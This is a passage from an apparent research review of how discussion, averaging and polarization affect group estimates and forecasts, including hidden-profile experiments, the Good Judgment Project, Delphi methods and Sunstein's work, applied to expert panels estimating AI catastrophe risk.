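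In the panel of three, the expert with the test result says 14% but expects the others to say 5%. The other two say 5% and expect everyone else to say the same. The average estimate is 8% and the average prediction is 5%, so the corrected estimate is 3 × 8% − 2 × 5% = 14%, which is what the panel would have said if everyone had known the result.

The match is exact only because one person in three held the fact. With one expert in ten, the same formula gives 7.7%, which is better than the simple average of 5.9% but still far below 14%. The formula also relies on the expert realising that the others haven't seen the result. If the expert predicts 14% for them too, the average prediction in the group of three rises to 8% and the correction disappears. It also can't recover a fact that its holder has misread, an error that a colleague might notice in conversation.

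### Does exchanging the facts help?

The model implies that mentioning more unshared facts would not make a group's estimate more accurate, because the members average their estimates anyway. Lavery, Franz and colleagues (1999) tested this in *The role of information exchange in predicting group accuracy*. They had 39 groups of three estimate the probability that each of 36 hypothetical high-school dropouts would return to school. Each case had nine facts, some given to every member and the rest to one member each. Some cases were hidden profiles, and in the rest the members' own facts already pointed towards the best estimate.

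On the hidden-profile cases, groups that discussed more unshared information were no more accurate. Accuracy depended instead on how accurate the members had been before they talked. A sample of 39 groups could easily miss a weak relationship between discussing unshared information and accuracy, but it would probably have revealed one as strong as Lu, Yuan and McLeod found in their pooled studies, which mostly involved choices.

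Two of the same researchers, Winquist and Larson, had found such a relationship when groups had to choose. In *Information pooling* (1998), they asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Groups spent more time on shared facts, but only members' initial preferences and the discussion of unshared facts affected the quality of their decisions. Gigone and Hastie also studied choices in 1997 and found that when a group overturned its initial majority, it tended to be right, which is hard to explain if discussion is only a way of counting votes.

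One plausible reason for the difference is that a group can always split the difference between numbers. Three people who say 14, 5 and 5 can settle on 8 without anyone giving a reason, but there is no midpoint between two professors, so a group that disagrees has to argue or vote. Time may also matter. Lavery and colleagues' groups worked through 36 cases, which left little time to work out how many percentage points an unfamiliar fact should add or subtract. A panel that spends a day on one question might do better. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) found that discussion made estimates more accurate on some tasks and less accurate on others.

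In later work on choices, people shared totals instead of facts. In *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds* (2018), Tausczik and Boons asked 13 online crowds of about 30 people each to choose among four job candidates. Each candidate had 18 test scores, and each person saw nine of them. Only 3% of the messages stated a specific score. People more often reported how many good scores they could see for each candidate. Adding up such totals counts a widely known score repeatedly. Twelve of the scores went to 20 people each and three went to a single person, so a common score could enter the sum 20 times as often as a unique one. Although these crowds were making a choice, they had turned it into a sum, so the same *n/N* weighting applied.

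### An experiment where the effect disappeared

Most participants in these studies only wanted the right answer. In *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect*, Myers (2018) also gave participants conflicting interests. He put 117 students into groups of three to make decisions such as which of two candidates a political club should endorse. Each student earned $10 if the group picked the eventual winner, and another $5 if it picked the candidate Myers had assigned that student to "lean" towards. In every group, one student leaned a different way from the other two.

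The students had two useful clues, such as which candidate had raised more money and which one a newspaper would endorse. Each clue was right two-thirds of the time. If both clues favour the same candidate, the odds for that candidate are 2 to 1 multiplied by 2 to 1, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. If the clues conflict, each candidate has a 50% chance. In some groups everyone knew both clues, and in others only one member knew the second. After talking and voting, each student wrote down a probability. The table compares these probabilities with what simple models predict for the option that the second clue favours.

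| Probability of the option favoured by the second clue | Clues agree | Clues conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the second clue has no effect | 67% | 33% |
| Prediction if one member knows it and the group averages | 71% | 39% |
| Prediction if everyone uses both clues | 80% | 50% |
| Students' answers when one member knew it | 68% | 49% |
| Students' answers when all members knew it | 69% | 53% |

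Myers reads both columns as evidence that the common knowledge effect was absent, but the column where the clues agree can't show this. Students who had both clues from the start said only 69%, about what a single clue justifies, so the answers would barely differ whether or not the second clue reached the others. The column where the clues conflict is much more informative. There, a clue that one member knew almost completely offset the one that all three knew, and the answers were about ten points higher than averaging predicts.

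Myers also used a statistical test to argue that any remaining effect was small. For the groups with conflicting clues, the test uses a gap of about one point in favour of the clue that one member knew. But the averages he reports differ by four points in the other direction, and the test would probably fail with that gap. Four points is still much less than the 11 that averaging would produce.

It is less clear that conflicting interests were responsible, since every group had them and Myers had no comparison group without them. The task also made sharing unusually easy. The other members lacked only one fact, and their sheets stated what it concerned and how reliable it would be, which groups rarely know about missing information. The member who knew the fact only had to say which candidate it favoured.

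Myers repeated the test with 80 residents at a public meeting about cuts to a school district's budget. In each group of five, some arguments about sports teams appeared in everyone's briefing packet and others in only one person's. Afterwards, people said they had thought about both sets equally and found them equally important. This is weak evidence, because residents could easily have thought of most of the arguments without a packet. Self-reports are also a poor way to detect the effect, since Gigone and Hastie's group members did not notice it in themselves.

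### How far colleagues move

The experiments differ in how much of a fact's weight the people who hear it accept. If those who did not know the fact beforehand adopt a share *s* of its proper effect, the group gives it a weight of

*(n + s × (N − n)) / N*

When *s* is 0, this is the *n/N* rule, which fits Gigone and Hastie's groups. When *s* is 1, the fact gets its full weight, as it nearly did in Myers's groups with conflicting clues. If the two experts without the test result each move halfway to the estimate it supports, from 5% to 9.5%, the panel reports 11%.

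A panel that follows the IDEA protocol can estimate *s* by comparing its experts' first and second estimates. If the expert with the test result describes it and the others still say 5%, the organiser can ask them why. They may doubt the result. In the laboratory, the researcher guarantees that every fact is true, but an expert reporting a confidential result may have misunderstood it, so colleagues who can't see the data are right to discount it somewhat. They may also have accepted the result without changing their estimates.

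## Experiments that set discussion against averaging

To test whether contact between people improves their estimates, researchers can have everyone write down a number, let some of them talk or see what others wrote, and then have everyone answer again. In a much-cited experiment of this kind, published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and three colleagues asked for quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Participants answered each question five times, and between rounds they saw the average of their group's answers, all of the answers, or nothing. Seeing other people's numbers brought the answers closer together and made people more confident, but did not make the answers more accurate. If a crowd shares a bias, its answers can bunch more tightly around the wrong value, and *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that this can look like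 agreement.

### Whose error counts

Participants in that experiment could not talk, so they had no way to learn why others had given different numbers. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, let people explain their answers. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building. About 90 students answered twice on their own. Two other sets of about the same size split into groups of eight to ten, saw their group's first answers, chatted online for 90 seconds and then answered again privately.

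The students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question. Those who chatted improved on 12 of the 16, whether the researchers paid them for their own accuracy or for their group's. In one set of groups, the median error on the height of the tallest building (2,723 feet) fell from 2,093 feet to 948.

Gürçay and colleagues then scored Lorenz's data with their own method and found that it also showed a benefit from seeing other people's estimates. When they scored their own data with Lorenz's method, they reached virtually the same conclusion as Lorenz, so the results of the two experiments did not really conflict.

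The difference probably lies partly in whether each method measures the error of individuals or of the group average. Gürçay and colleagues' tests compare the errors of individual students, who can move closer to the truth while their average gets no better. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Joshua Becker and two colleagues re-analysed the same chats and found that the group mean had moved closer to the truth in 55% of cases, which is not reliably better than chance. The chats clearly improved the students' individual estimates, but they may have done little to improve the average.

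### Who moves the average

Becker and colleagues suspected that in an open discussion a few people end up with most of the influence. In their model, one member has weight *C* and the others share the rest equally:

*estimate after discussion = C × the influential member's estimate + (1 − C) × the average of the others' estimates*

In the earlier example, three experts estimate 10, 20 and 60 when the true value is 24. Their mean is 30, an error of 6. If the expert who said 20 gets half the weight and the other two split the rest equally, the group ends at 27.5. If the expert who said 10 gets half, it ends at 25. Both are closer to the truth than the mean. If the expert who said 60 gets half, the group ends at 37.5 and its error more than doubles. Two of the three experts are on the same side of the mean as the truth, so if each is equally likely to be the influential one, discussion has a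 two-in-three chance of helping. An influential member can also pull a group past the truth, but people in these experiments rarely moved that far.

To test the model, Becker and colleagues put 4,000 people into online groups of 20. They chose ten questions on which the majority would start on the wrong side of the mean almost as often as on the right side. Half the groups chatted for three minutes, while members of the other groups saw one another's estimates and revised their own several times without talking. The group's mean improved in 54% of the groups that chatted and 45% of those that exchanged estimates, and neither figure differs reliably from chance.

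Chatting improved the group's mean estimate 69% of the time when most members began on the same side of the mean as the true answer, and 40% of the time when most began on the other side. Starting positions made little difference in groups that only exchanged numbers. Chat groups were also more likely to improve when their most talkative member had started on the correct side, though talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones.

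Nobody can count the members on the truth's side without knowing the truth, but the distribution of first estimates gives a hint. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 people. When most guesses are low and a few are enormous, as often happens with unfamiliar quantities, the enormous guesses pull the mean far above what most people think. Giving one person extra influence then tends to help, because a person chosen at random is unlikely to have made an enormous guess. When the guesses are spread more evenly, equal influence works better. In the lopsided case, taking the median would also limit the damage from extreme guesses, and it doesn't require a meeting.

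Confident people tend to have more influence in meetings, and whether that helps depends on whether they also know more. Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021), in *Wise teamwork*, studied 969 face-to-face discussions of numerical questions. Groups in which confidence was a poor guide to knowledge were less likely to benefit from talking, and their answers ended up less accurate. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) reached a similar conclusion through modelling. Groups did well when each member's influence matched their skill, and in simulations averaging beat discussion when the members were about equally skilled.

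The students in Gürçay and colleagues' groups had some sense of this. On 12 of the 16 questions, the member with the best first answer changed their answer less than the others did, and on all 16 the member with the worst first answer changed theirs more. Even so, no group reliably did as well as its best member's first answer, which is a hard standard because in a group of nine someone will often be close by luck.

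### Four small groups against 1,400 people

If a group can go wrong by following one person, an organiser could run several separate groups and average their answers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested this on 5,180 people in the audience at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone privately answered all eight again.

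The main analysis uses the 280 groups that returned complete answers, or 1,400 people. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups (20 people) gave an error 49% smaller than averaging the first answers of all 1,400. The agreed answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of the same people's first answers. The researchers repeated the procedure in a laboratory with 20 groups of students, and the average of four groups was more accurate than the average of the whole audience.

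Adding people to a large crowd does little to correct a mistake that most of them share. The groups' agreed answers were slightly less biased than the average of their members' first answers, and averaging the answers of four groups was enough to cancel many of the groups' separate mistakes.

The average of the private answers people gave after the discussion was more accurate overall than the agreed answers, though this varied by question. Members of the same group had converged, while the groups had moved further apart. Choosing each person from a different group cut the error by a further 26% on average, and the average answer of five people chosen this way was more accurate than the average of the whole audience's first answers. On questions that nobody had discussed, answering a second time reduced the error by less than 3%.

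The study's tiny p-values make these results look more secure than they are, because they come from a thousand overlapping samples of the same people answering four questions. Discussion could have spread an error on at least one of four different questions. The laboratory groups answered the same four as the original participants, so their results don't rule this out.

### Trading guesses or working it out

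Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the agreed answers with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. The real groups were more accurate than all seven. The students in the laboratory rated sharing arguments and reasoning together highest among the ways they had reached agreement, but the researchers had no recordings to check this against.

Several of the same researchers later collected the conversations. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 900 people in Argentina, all using text chatrooms. In the first, 500 people in 125 groups of four answered eight questions alone, discussed four of them for up to five minutes each, and then answered all eight again.

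The researchers measured error in units of the typical spread of answers to the same question, so that they could combine questions answered in different units, such as steps and kilograms. The average of a group's four first answers had an error of 1.18, and the answer the group agreed on had an error of 0.72, 39% lower. The four members contributed about equally to the chats regardless of their rank in accuracy or confidence, so a few dominant experts probably do not explain the gain.

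Ten trained raters then read every conversation and scored it from 0 to 10 on each of two approaches. Some groups mostly shared their first guesses and combined them. Others used Fermi estimation, which means breaking the question into parts, guessing each part and calculating an answer. Two groups estimated the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk, which has 206, and both agreed on 250. One compared the monument to a 20-storey building, settled on 15 steps per storey, and lowered its answer after deciding that the resulting 300 was too high. The other traded guesses of 75, 100, 300 and 400.

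Across all the conversations, those with more Fermi estimation tended to have lower error (a correlation of −0.20), and those with more trading of numbers tended to have higher error (0.16). These correlations are weak, and the Fermi score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in error between conversations. However, groups that used Fermi estimation had not started out more accurate, and longer conversations were not significantly better. Five language models scored the transcripts from a written definition of the method and largely agreed with the human raters.

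A correlation can't show that the method caused the improvement, so the second study assigned groups a method. Sixty groups of four watched a short instructional video before their chats. Half were told to share their estimates and combine them however they liked, and half were told to split the problem into smaller estimates and calculate. The Fermi groups had lower error, but the difference was small and only just significant (p = 0.04). Their agreed answers beat 73% of their members' first answers, against 63% in the groups that shared numbers. Both kinds of group had the same time limit, so this is the best evidence that what people do in a discussion affects its accuracy, beyond the effect of having one.

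The third study tested whether the method needs a group. Eighty people used Fermi estimation in groups of four, and another 80 used it alone, typing their reasoning into an empty chatroom. Both sets improved on the questions they worked through, but the people in groups improved much more. They also more often wrote things like "too much" or "better", which suggests they were catching one another's bad assumptions.

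This comparison does not quite settle the matter, because it compares a person who has talked with three others to a person who has talked with nobody. Hearing three other estimates would help even if no one reasoned about them. A stricter test would compare the group's answer with the average of four people who had each used the method alone.

### What people learn from one conversation

A group can also make its members better at later questions. Psychologists in Göttingen, some of whom also worked on hidden profiles, have studied this by asking people to estimate distances between European capitals. In *How Much Group is Necessary?* (Stern, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2017), 183 students first estimated ten distances alone. Some then discussed ten further distances in groups of three, some discussed only the first of the ten and then worked apart, and some never talked.

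One conversation was enough to improve the students' private estimates, which had been off by about 48% on average. On the next question, the error was 26% for students who would keep meeting and 30% for those who had already split up, and it stayed close to those levels. Students who never talked did not improve. Nearly all the improvement was among the weaker members, while the best member of each group stayed about the same.

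The students learned the scale of the distances. Their estimates moved into the right range, but they got no better at telling which of two distances was longer. Stern and colleagues explain that a conversation can teach scale because it is easy to show that New York doesn't have 200 million inhabitants, when the whole United States has about 320 million. It is much harder to show that the city has seven million and not six. There may also be a simpler explanation. Students as a whole tended not to overestimate or underestimate these distances, so anyone who moved towards the middle would have become more accurate. In a second experiment, participants estimated the weights of objects, a task with a strong common bias, and a single conversation still gave a lasting gain.

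The groups that kept meeting gained little from agreeing on an answer. Their joint estimates were off by 25.1%, compared with 23.4% for the average of the private estimates members wrote just before talking, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier conversations had already improved those private estimates.

### Teams that forecast real events

Trivia questions differ from forecasts because someone in the room may know the answer. The Good Judgment Project tested discussion on forecasts in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to study predictions about world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, in which volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain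 date.

The project randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25 (15 in the second year). Team members shared news articles and criticised one another's reasons, but still gave individual forecasts. The researchers used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared error, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table gives the scores of forecasters with no training in probability, by when they made the forecast.

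| Average Brier score | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in teams | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Teams did better in both years, and in the first year most of their advantage appeared later in the period a question was open. This makes sense if teams help mainly by finding and sharing news. People who had taken a 45-minute course in probability showed the same pattern. Seeing the spread of other people's forecasts also helped, but less than being able to talk.

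Because assignment was random, this is stronger evidence than most field studies offer. It does not isolate the effect of discussion, however, because the teams were also coached on how to work together and hold one another to high standards of evidence. In the second year, the project put its 60 most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into five teams of their own. They scored 0.25, 0.19 and 0.07 in the three periods, far better than anyone else. They also updated more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for ordinary teams. No equally good forecasters worked alone for comparison, so the results can't separate the effect of working in these teams from the forecasters' own ability.

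These are again the scores of individuals. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) provides the comparison with averaging by combining the forecasts within each condition. Teams still beat the averages of people working alone, so their advantage went beyond members moving towards one another, which averaging could have achieved without any conversation.

The comparison with prediction markets is closer. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of more than 2,400 people and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of people's forecasts, as Sunstein would have expected. But team forecasts were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for its usual errors.

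The most useful correction was to push the average away from 50%. Ungar and colleagues reason that people who know little about a question stay near 50% and pull the average towards it. One common formula raises the odds to a power, so that with a power of three, an average of 60% becomes 77%. A panel on AI catastrophe should not copy this step blindly, since a power of three would also turn an average of 8% into less than 0.1%. Ungar and colleagues doubted that one strength of correction would suit every problem.

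Ville Satopää and others later analysed the tournament and split the gains into less noise, less bias and more information, according to a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts. Working in teams improved the score by about 0.05 compared with training only, and about 0.03 of that came from less noise. Averaging also removes noise, so an organiser could get part of the benefit of teams with much less effort by averaging the forecasts of enough people working alone.

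### Estimate, talk, estimate again

The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol are designed to keep the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree. Researchers call the pattern "estimate-talk-estimate", because participants make private estimates before and after they exchange reasons. An organiser then averages the revised estimates by a fixed rule, so no one has to persuade the group to accept a number.

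The main difference between Delphi and IDEA is whether participants talk directly. In Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, a moderator passes reasons between participants who never meet, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), the experts talk to each other but still give their final estimates in private.

Several of the experiments above followed much the same steps as the IDEA protocol, though none tested the protocol itself. In the newest, by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, people's private answers improved much more on the questions they had discussed than on the others, but the researchers acknowledge that people had also spent more time on the discussed questions. The results from Becker and colleagues are the least encouraging, because in their 200 groups neither chatting nor exchanging numbers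 reliably improved the average of the revised estimates. Navajas and colleagues found the largest gains, but in one-minute conversations about four questions.

*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found similar improvements whether people saw every number or only the average, so an organiser probably loses little by simplifying the feedback. Older studies suggest that sharing reasons matters more. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment in which a Delphi group that saw reasons as well as numbers was more accurate than one that saw only numbers. They also cite a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, which found that Delphi groups usually did better than people working independently and beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, with two ties. That count gives small and large experiments equal weight.

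The evidence supports private revision after discussion more firmly than it supports discussion itself. Navajas and colleagues found that private revisions beat agreed answers, and Stern and colleagues found no sign that agreeing on an answer added anything. Private revisions also leave a record of how far each person moved. An organiser with a large panel could split it into several small groups that don't communicate, then average all the revised estimates. If a persuasive member misleads one group, the others still count for most of the result.

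### Questions that someone can check

Discussion helped most when people could expose a bad answer or build a better one from parts that others could check. It did harm when influence went to people whose estimates were on the opposite side of the average from the truth and nothing in the conversation revealed this. A panel estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe can do some of this checking, for example by pointing out that a member has given extinction a higher probability than catastrophe of any kind, which is impossible. But such checks rule out only impossible answers and leave a wide range of possible ones.

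Breaking the question into steps could help, as it did for the Obelisk. A panel could separately estimate whether a dangerous capability appears, whether someone misuses it and whether the defences fail. Members could then discuss the parts that some of them know well. But an error in one step carries through when the estimates are multiplied, and the panel can't check its answer as easily as people can count the steps of a staircase.

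It also matters whether the influential people start above or below the mean. If four experts say 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, three of them are below the mean of 14.25%. A discussion that gave extra influence to one of the four at random would therefore usually pull the group's estimate below the mean, and nobody could tell whether this was an improvement.

Almost all the questions in these experiments had answers that the researchers already knew or would soon learn. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none stayed open for more than 418. Because the answers came so soon, the project could show people their scores, find its superforecasters and work out how to correct its averages. Organisers of panels on long-run risks, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, can do this only with short-run questions, and have to hope that skill on those questions carries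 over to long-run ones.

Even scores that arrive quickly are weak evidence of who forecasts rare events better. In September 2011, the project asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, though the teams may still have had the better forecast. Steady forecasts of 15% and 19% would have earned about the same scores.

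## Studies of groups that move to extremes

Research on group polarization began with questions that have no correct answer, unlike the experiments on numerical estimates, such as a building's height, where researchers could check whether talking brought people nearer the truth. The polarization research shows which way groups move after talking, and much of the later dispute is about whether that movement is a mistake.

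### From risky choices to attitudes

In *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a 1961 master's thesis at MIT, James Stoner asked male graduate students of management to advise imaginary people who had to choose between a safe option and a risky but more attractive one. One of these people could keep a secure job or join a new company that might fail. The students gave the lowest chance of the company proving financially sound that they would accept before recommending the move. They answered alone, discussed the problem until their group agreed, then gave their private opinions again.

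Sunstein (2000) reports in *Deliberative Trouble?* that 12 of the 13 groups moved towards greater risk. For example, a group whose members had privately demanded chances of success of 3, 5, 5 and 7 in 10 might agree on 3. The students' private opinions also moved towards risk, so they were not merely giving in to end the meeting. Other researchers soon repeated the result with groups of men and groups of women, and it became known as the "risky shift".

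These groups were asked how much risk is worth taking, so they had not misjudged any risk. Someone who would accept a 3-in-10 chance of success may want the new job more than someone who insists on 7 in 10.

Some problems reliably move groups towards caution, such as whether to marry, or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. In Stoner's data, groups moved most towards risk on problems where their members had leaned strongly that way before they talked, and hardly moved where members had started near the middle of the scale. This suggested that discussion pushes groups further in whichever direction they already lean, towards risk or caution.

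Group discussion can also strengthen attitudes that have nothing to do with risk. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they tended to like, and Americans, whom they tended to dislike. After discussion, they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. The psychologists David Myers and George Bishop then grouped white Americans by their level of racial prejudice and had them discuss whether white racism was responsible for the conditions that African Americans faced in cities. After talking, the more prejudiced groups rejected the idea more firmly, and the less prejudiced groups accepted it more firmly.

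The two sets of groups therefore ended up further apart than they began. In the textbook section *Group Polarization*, Myers and Twenge connect this to conflicts that grow as people on both sides talk mostly with those who agree with them. Later studies found the same pattern in judgments of guilt, architecture and the attractiveness of people shown in slides. The eleven experiments in *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*, most of them from West Germany, extended the research to probability estimates and negotiating positions.

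### New arguments or a wish to look good

In polarization, a group's average opinion moves. Simple conformity would not produce this shift, because if people only moved towards one another, and all by a similar proportion, their opinions would bunch more tightly around the same average. Psychologists have two main explanations for the shift.

According to persuasive arguments theory, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, members change their minds because they hear good reasons that are new to them. Suppose there are six arguments on each side of a question, all equally strong, and a person's position is the number of arguments they know in favour minus the number they know against. Each of three people knows three arguments in favour and the same one argument against, so each starts at +2. If their arguments in favour together cover all six, a full discussion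 moves everyone to +5. If all three had known the same arguments, nobody would have heard anything new and they would all have stayed at +2.

Social comparison theory explains group polarization by people's wish to see themselves, and be seen, as at least slightly better than average on something the group values. A student who thinks of himself as bold may discover that his friends would accept longer odds than he would, and so become willing to take more risk. Others who find they are more timid than the group have the same reason to move, so the group's average shifts towards risk. If the group values prudence, the same motive produces a shift towards caution.

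The theories differ on what should happen when people learn one another's positions without hearing any reasons. In 1967, Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt found that this alone produced a substantial risky shift, about half as large as the shift after discussion. That seems to favour social comparison, but Sunstein points out that other people's positions are also evidence, so someone may move because five sensible people disagree with them, even if they don't care what those five think of them.

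When most members of a group lean the same way, both theories predict the same shift. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Vinokur and Burnstein therefore formed groups from two subgroups of similar size on opposite sides. The gap between the subgroups should grow if people want to look like good members of their own side, but it should shrink if they respond to new arguments, because each side has reasons that the other has not heard.

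The gap mostly shrank. According to Sunstein, it shrank most on obscure matters of fact, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lies, moderately on matters of taste, and least on well-known public questions such as capital punishment. Mendelberg (2002), in *The Deliberative Citizen*, a review of research on political discussion, takes this last result as a sign that persuasive arguments theory works poorly for questions of value. But the theory itself predicts little movement when people have already heard the main arguments, as most have on capital punishment, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

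An experiment by Martin Kaplan and Charles Miller better supports a difference between questions of fact and questions of value. In their mock juries, exchanging information largely drove compensatory awards, which depend on what the injury cost, while social pressure largely drove punitive damages, which depend on how much punishment the defendant deserves.

In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determines of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur argued that persuasive arguments alone adequately explained polarization, against critics who thought that social comparison also contributed. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of the published tests supported the critics. Each process produced polarization when the experimenters left little room for the other, and the two usually occur together in ordinary discussion. Persuasive arguments tended to have larger effects,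 but Mendelberg calls such comparisons of effect size "rather fragile".

People can also become more extreme in their views by repeating them. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member stated an opinion and found that repetition alone had this effect. The effect was larger when members adopted one another's arguments.

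Agreement also makes people more confident. Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez found in 1995 that talking a decision over with others raised people's confidence in it without improving the decision. Sunstein suggests that this confidence may lead people to more extreme positions, and that people who already hold extreme positions tend to be more confident, which gives them more influence over the group. He also thinks people may understate their views when alone, for fear of seeming extreme, and speak more freely once others agree, though he knew of no direct test of this. If he is right, some of the apparent movement is only people stating views they already held.

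### Sunstein's law

Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, extended these findings to public life, arguing that deliberation tends to move a group, and the individuals in it, to a more extreme point in the direction they leaned before they talked. In one of the paper's examples, people who think global warming is a serious problem insist on severe measures against it after discussion.

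He relies on the psychologists' two mechanisms, social influence and a limited pool of arguments. A group that leans one way will know more arguments for that side, so even an honest and open discussion gives its members a biased sample of the arguments. The three people who moved to +5 in the example above did nothing wrong, but someone who knew all twelve arguments would be at 0.

People move further toward an extreme when they like the other members of their group, when they see themselves as sharing an identity (such as being Republicans), or when they have a rival group in mind. They are also likely to move further if they keep meeting without hearing from outsiders. Sunstein called this an "iterated polarization game", but he found no study of one and acknowledged that nothing in the literature explained why groups stop moving.

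Members who dislike where a group is heading may also leave. Suppose seven people stand at −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale of support for some policy, with an average of 2. If the two least enthusiastic leave, the average rises to 3. The group has become more extreme although nobody has changed their mind, and anyone who then joins the discussion will hear fewer objections. This matters for any long-running community, including those concerned with AI risk. A laboratory group that meets once for an hour cannot reproduce this effect because the session is too short for members to leave the group.

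Group polarization has so many exceptions that "law" is a strong word for it, and Sunstein lists most of them himself. Groups split evenly between two sides tend to move towards the middle. People with long-considered views hardly move, and a group with a member who knows the answer to a factual question usually moves towards that answer. A minority that argues unusually well can move the others towards its view.

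Sunstein thinks like-minded groups can be useful, but he does not want them to be isolated from everyone else. Members of low status have little influence in mixed groups, and they may need to talk among themselves before they can develop a case that others will listen to.

### Juries, citizens and judges

The largest study Sunstein describes is a mock-jury experiment that he, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman ran with about 3,000 people in 500 juries. Jurors privately judged how severely to punish a company and how much it should pay in punitive damages, then deliberated and agreed on a verdict. Deliberation made juries that leaned towards severity more severe and those that leaned towards leniency more lenient. Damages awards were often at least as high as the highest amount any member had favoured in private.

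The spread of opinion in a jury made no difference to its shift. On a scale from −5 to +5, a jury with two members at 0, two at 2 and two at 4 would move about as far as one with a member at 1, four at 2 and one at 3, because both have a median of 2. This is some evidence against the idea that some disagreement is enough to protect a group from moving to extremes.

Discussion raised high dollar awards a great deal, but it also raised low awards, unless they were zero, where simple polarization would have lowered them. The researchers attributed this "severity shift" to an advantage in argument, because it is easy to say that a company needs a strong signal and harder to argue as forcefully for a smaller sum. A group can therefore move in a direction that depends on the topic instead of on where its members started. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui found something similar when they had people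 decide how to divide money with a stranger. Discussion moved groups towards equal shares whatever their members had thought before.

Here too, the direction of a shift can depend on the baseline. Sunstein imagines a jury whose private awards average $1.5 million but have a median of $1 million, because a few jurors want very large sums. If that jury awards $1.3 million, it has moved up from its median and down from its mean. This study measured shifts from the median, so by its measure the jury would be more severe after talking.

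In 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 Colorado citizens in ten groups, usually of six, for an experiment named after a proposed national "Deliberation Day". Five groups came from liberal Boulder and five from conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and an international treaty on global warming, and tried to reach a joint position. Members recorded their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

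After discussing each question for about fifteen minutes, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. The most striking shift was on global warming, where the Colorado Springs participants went from close to neutral on average to opposing the treaty. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before. The study had only ten groups, and their discussions were short, with no briefing papers or experts, but many ordinary conversations about politics are also short and lack these things.

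Federal appeals judges usually sit in panels of three, and the courts assign them to cases more or less at random, so chance decides whether a judge sits with colleagues appointed by presidents of the same party. Sunstein, Schkade and two colleagues compared judges' votes on panels with different mixes of Republican and Democratic appointees. In many politically contested areas, Republican appointees voted most conservatively, and Democratic appointees most liberally, when presidents of their own party had appointed both of their colleagues. On abortion and capital punishment, however, judges voted much the same way whoever sat with them, which fits the finding that settled views are hard to change.

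Because judges are randomly assigned to panels, this is unusually good evidence that colleagues influence experts, but it does not show that discussion made anyone more extreme. Nobody records what judges think of a case before they confer, so their votes cannot be compared with their earlier views. A judge may also go along with two colleagues to avoid writing a dissent that will change nothing. A single judge from the other party may restrain the majority by threatening to point out that it has ignored a precedent. For a panel of scientists, the closest lesson is that the choice of members can influence the conclusion even when all are qualified.

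### Groups that do not polarize

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. The organisers draw a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing papers and assign them at random to small groups. Moderators keep the discussions on track, and between sessions the participants question panels of experts. The participants don't have to reach agreement, and they answer the same confidential questionnaire before and after deliberating.

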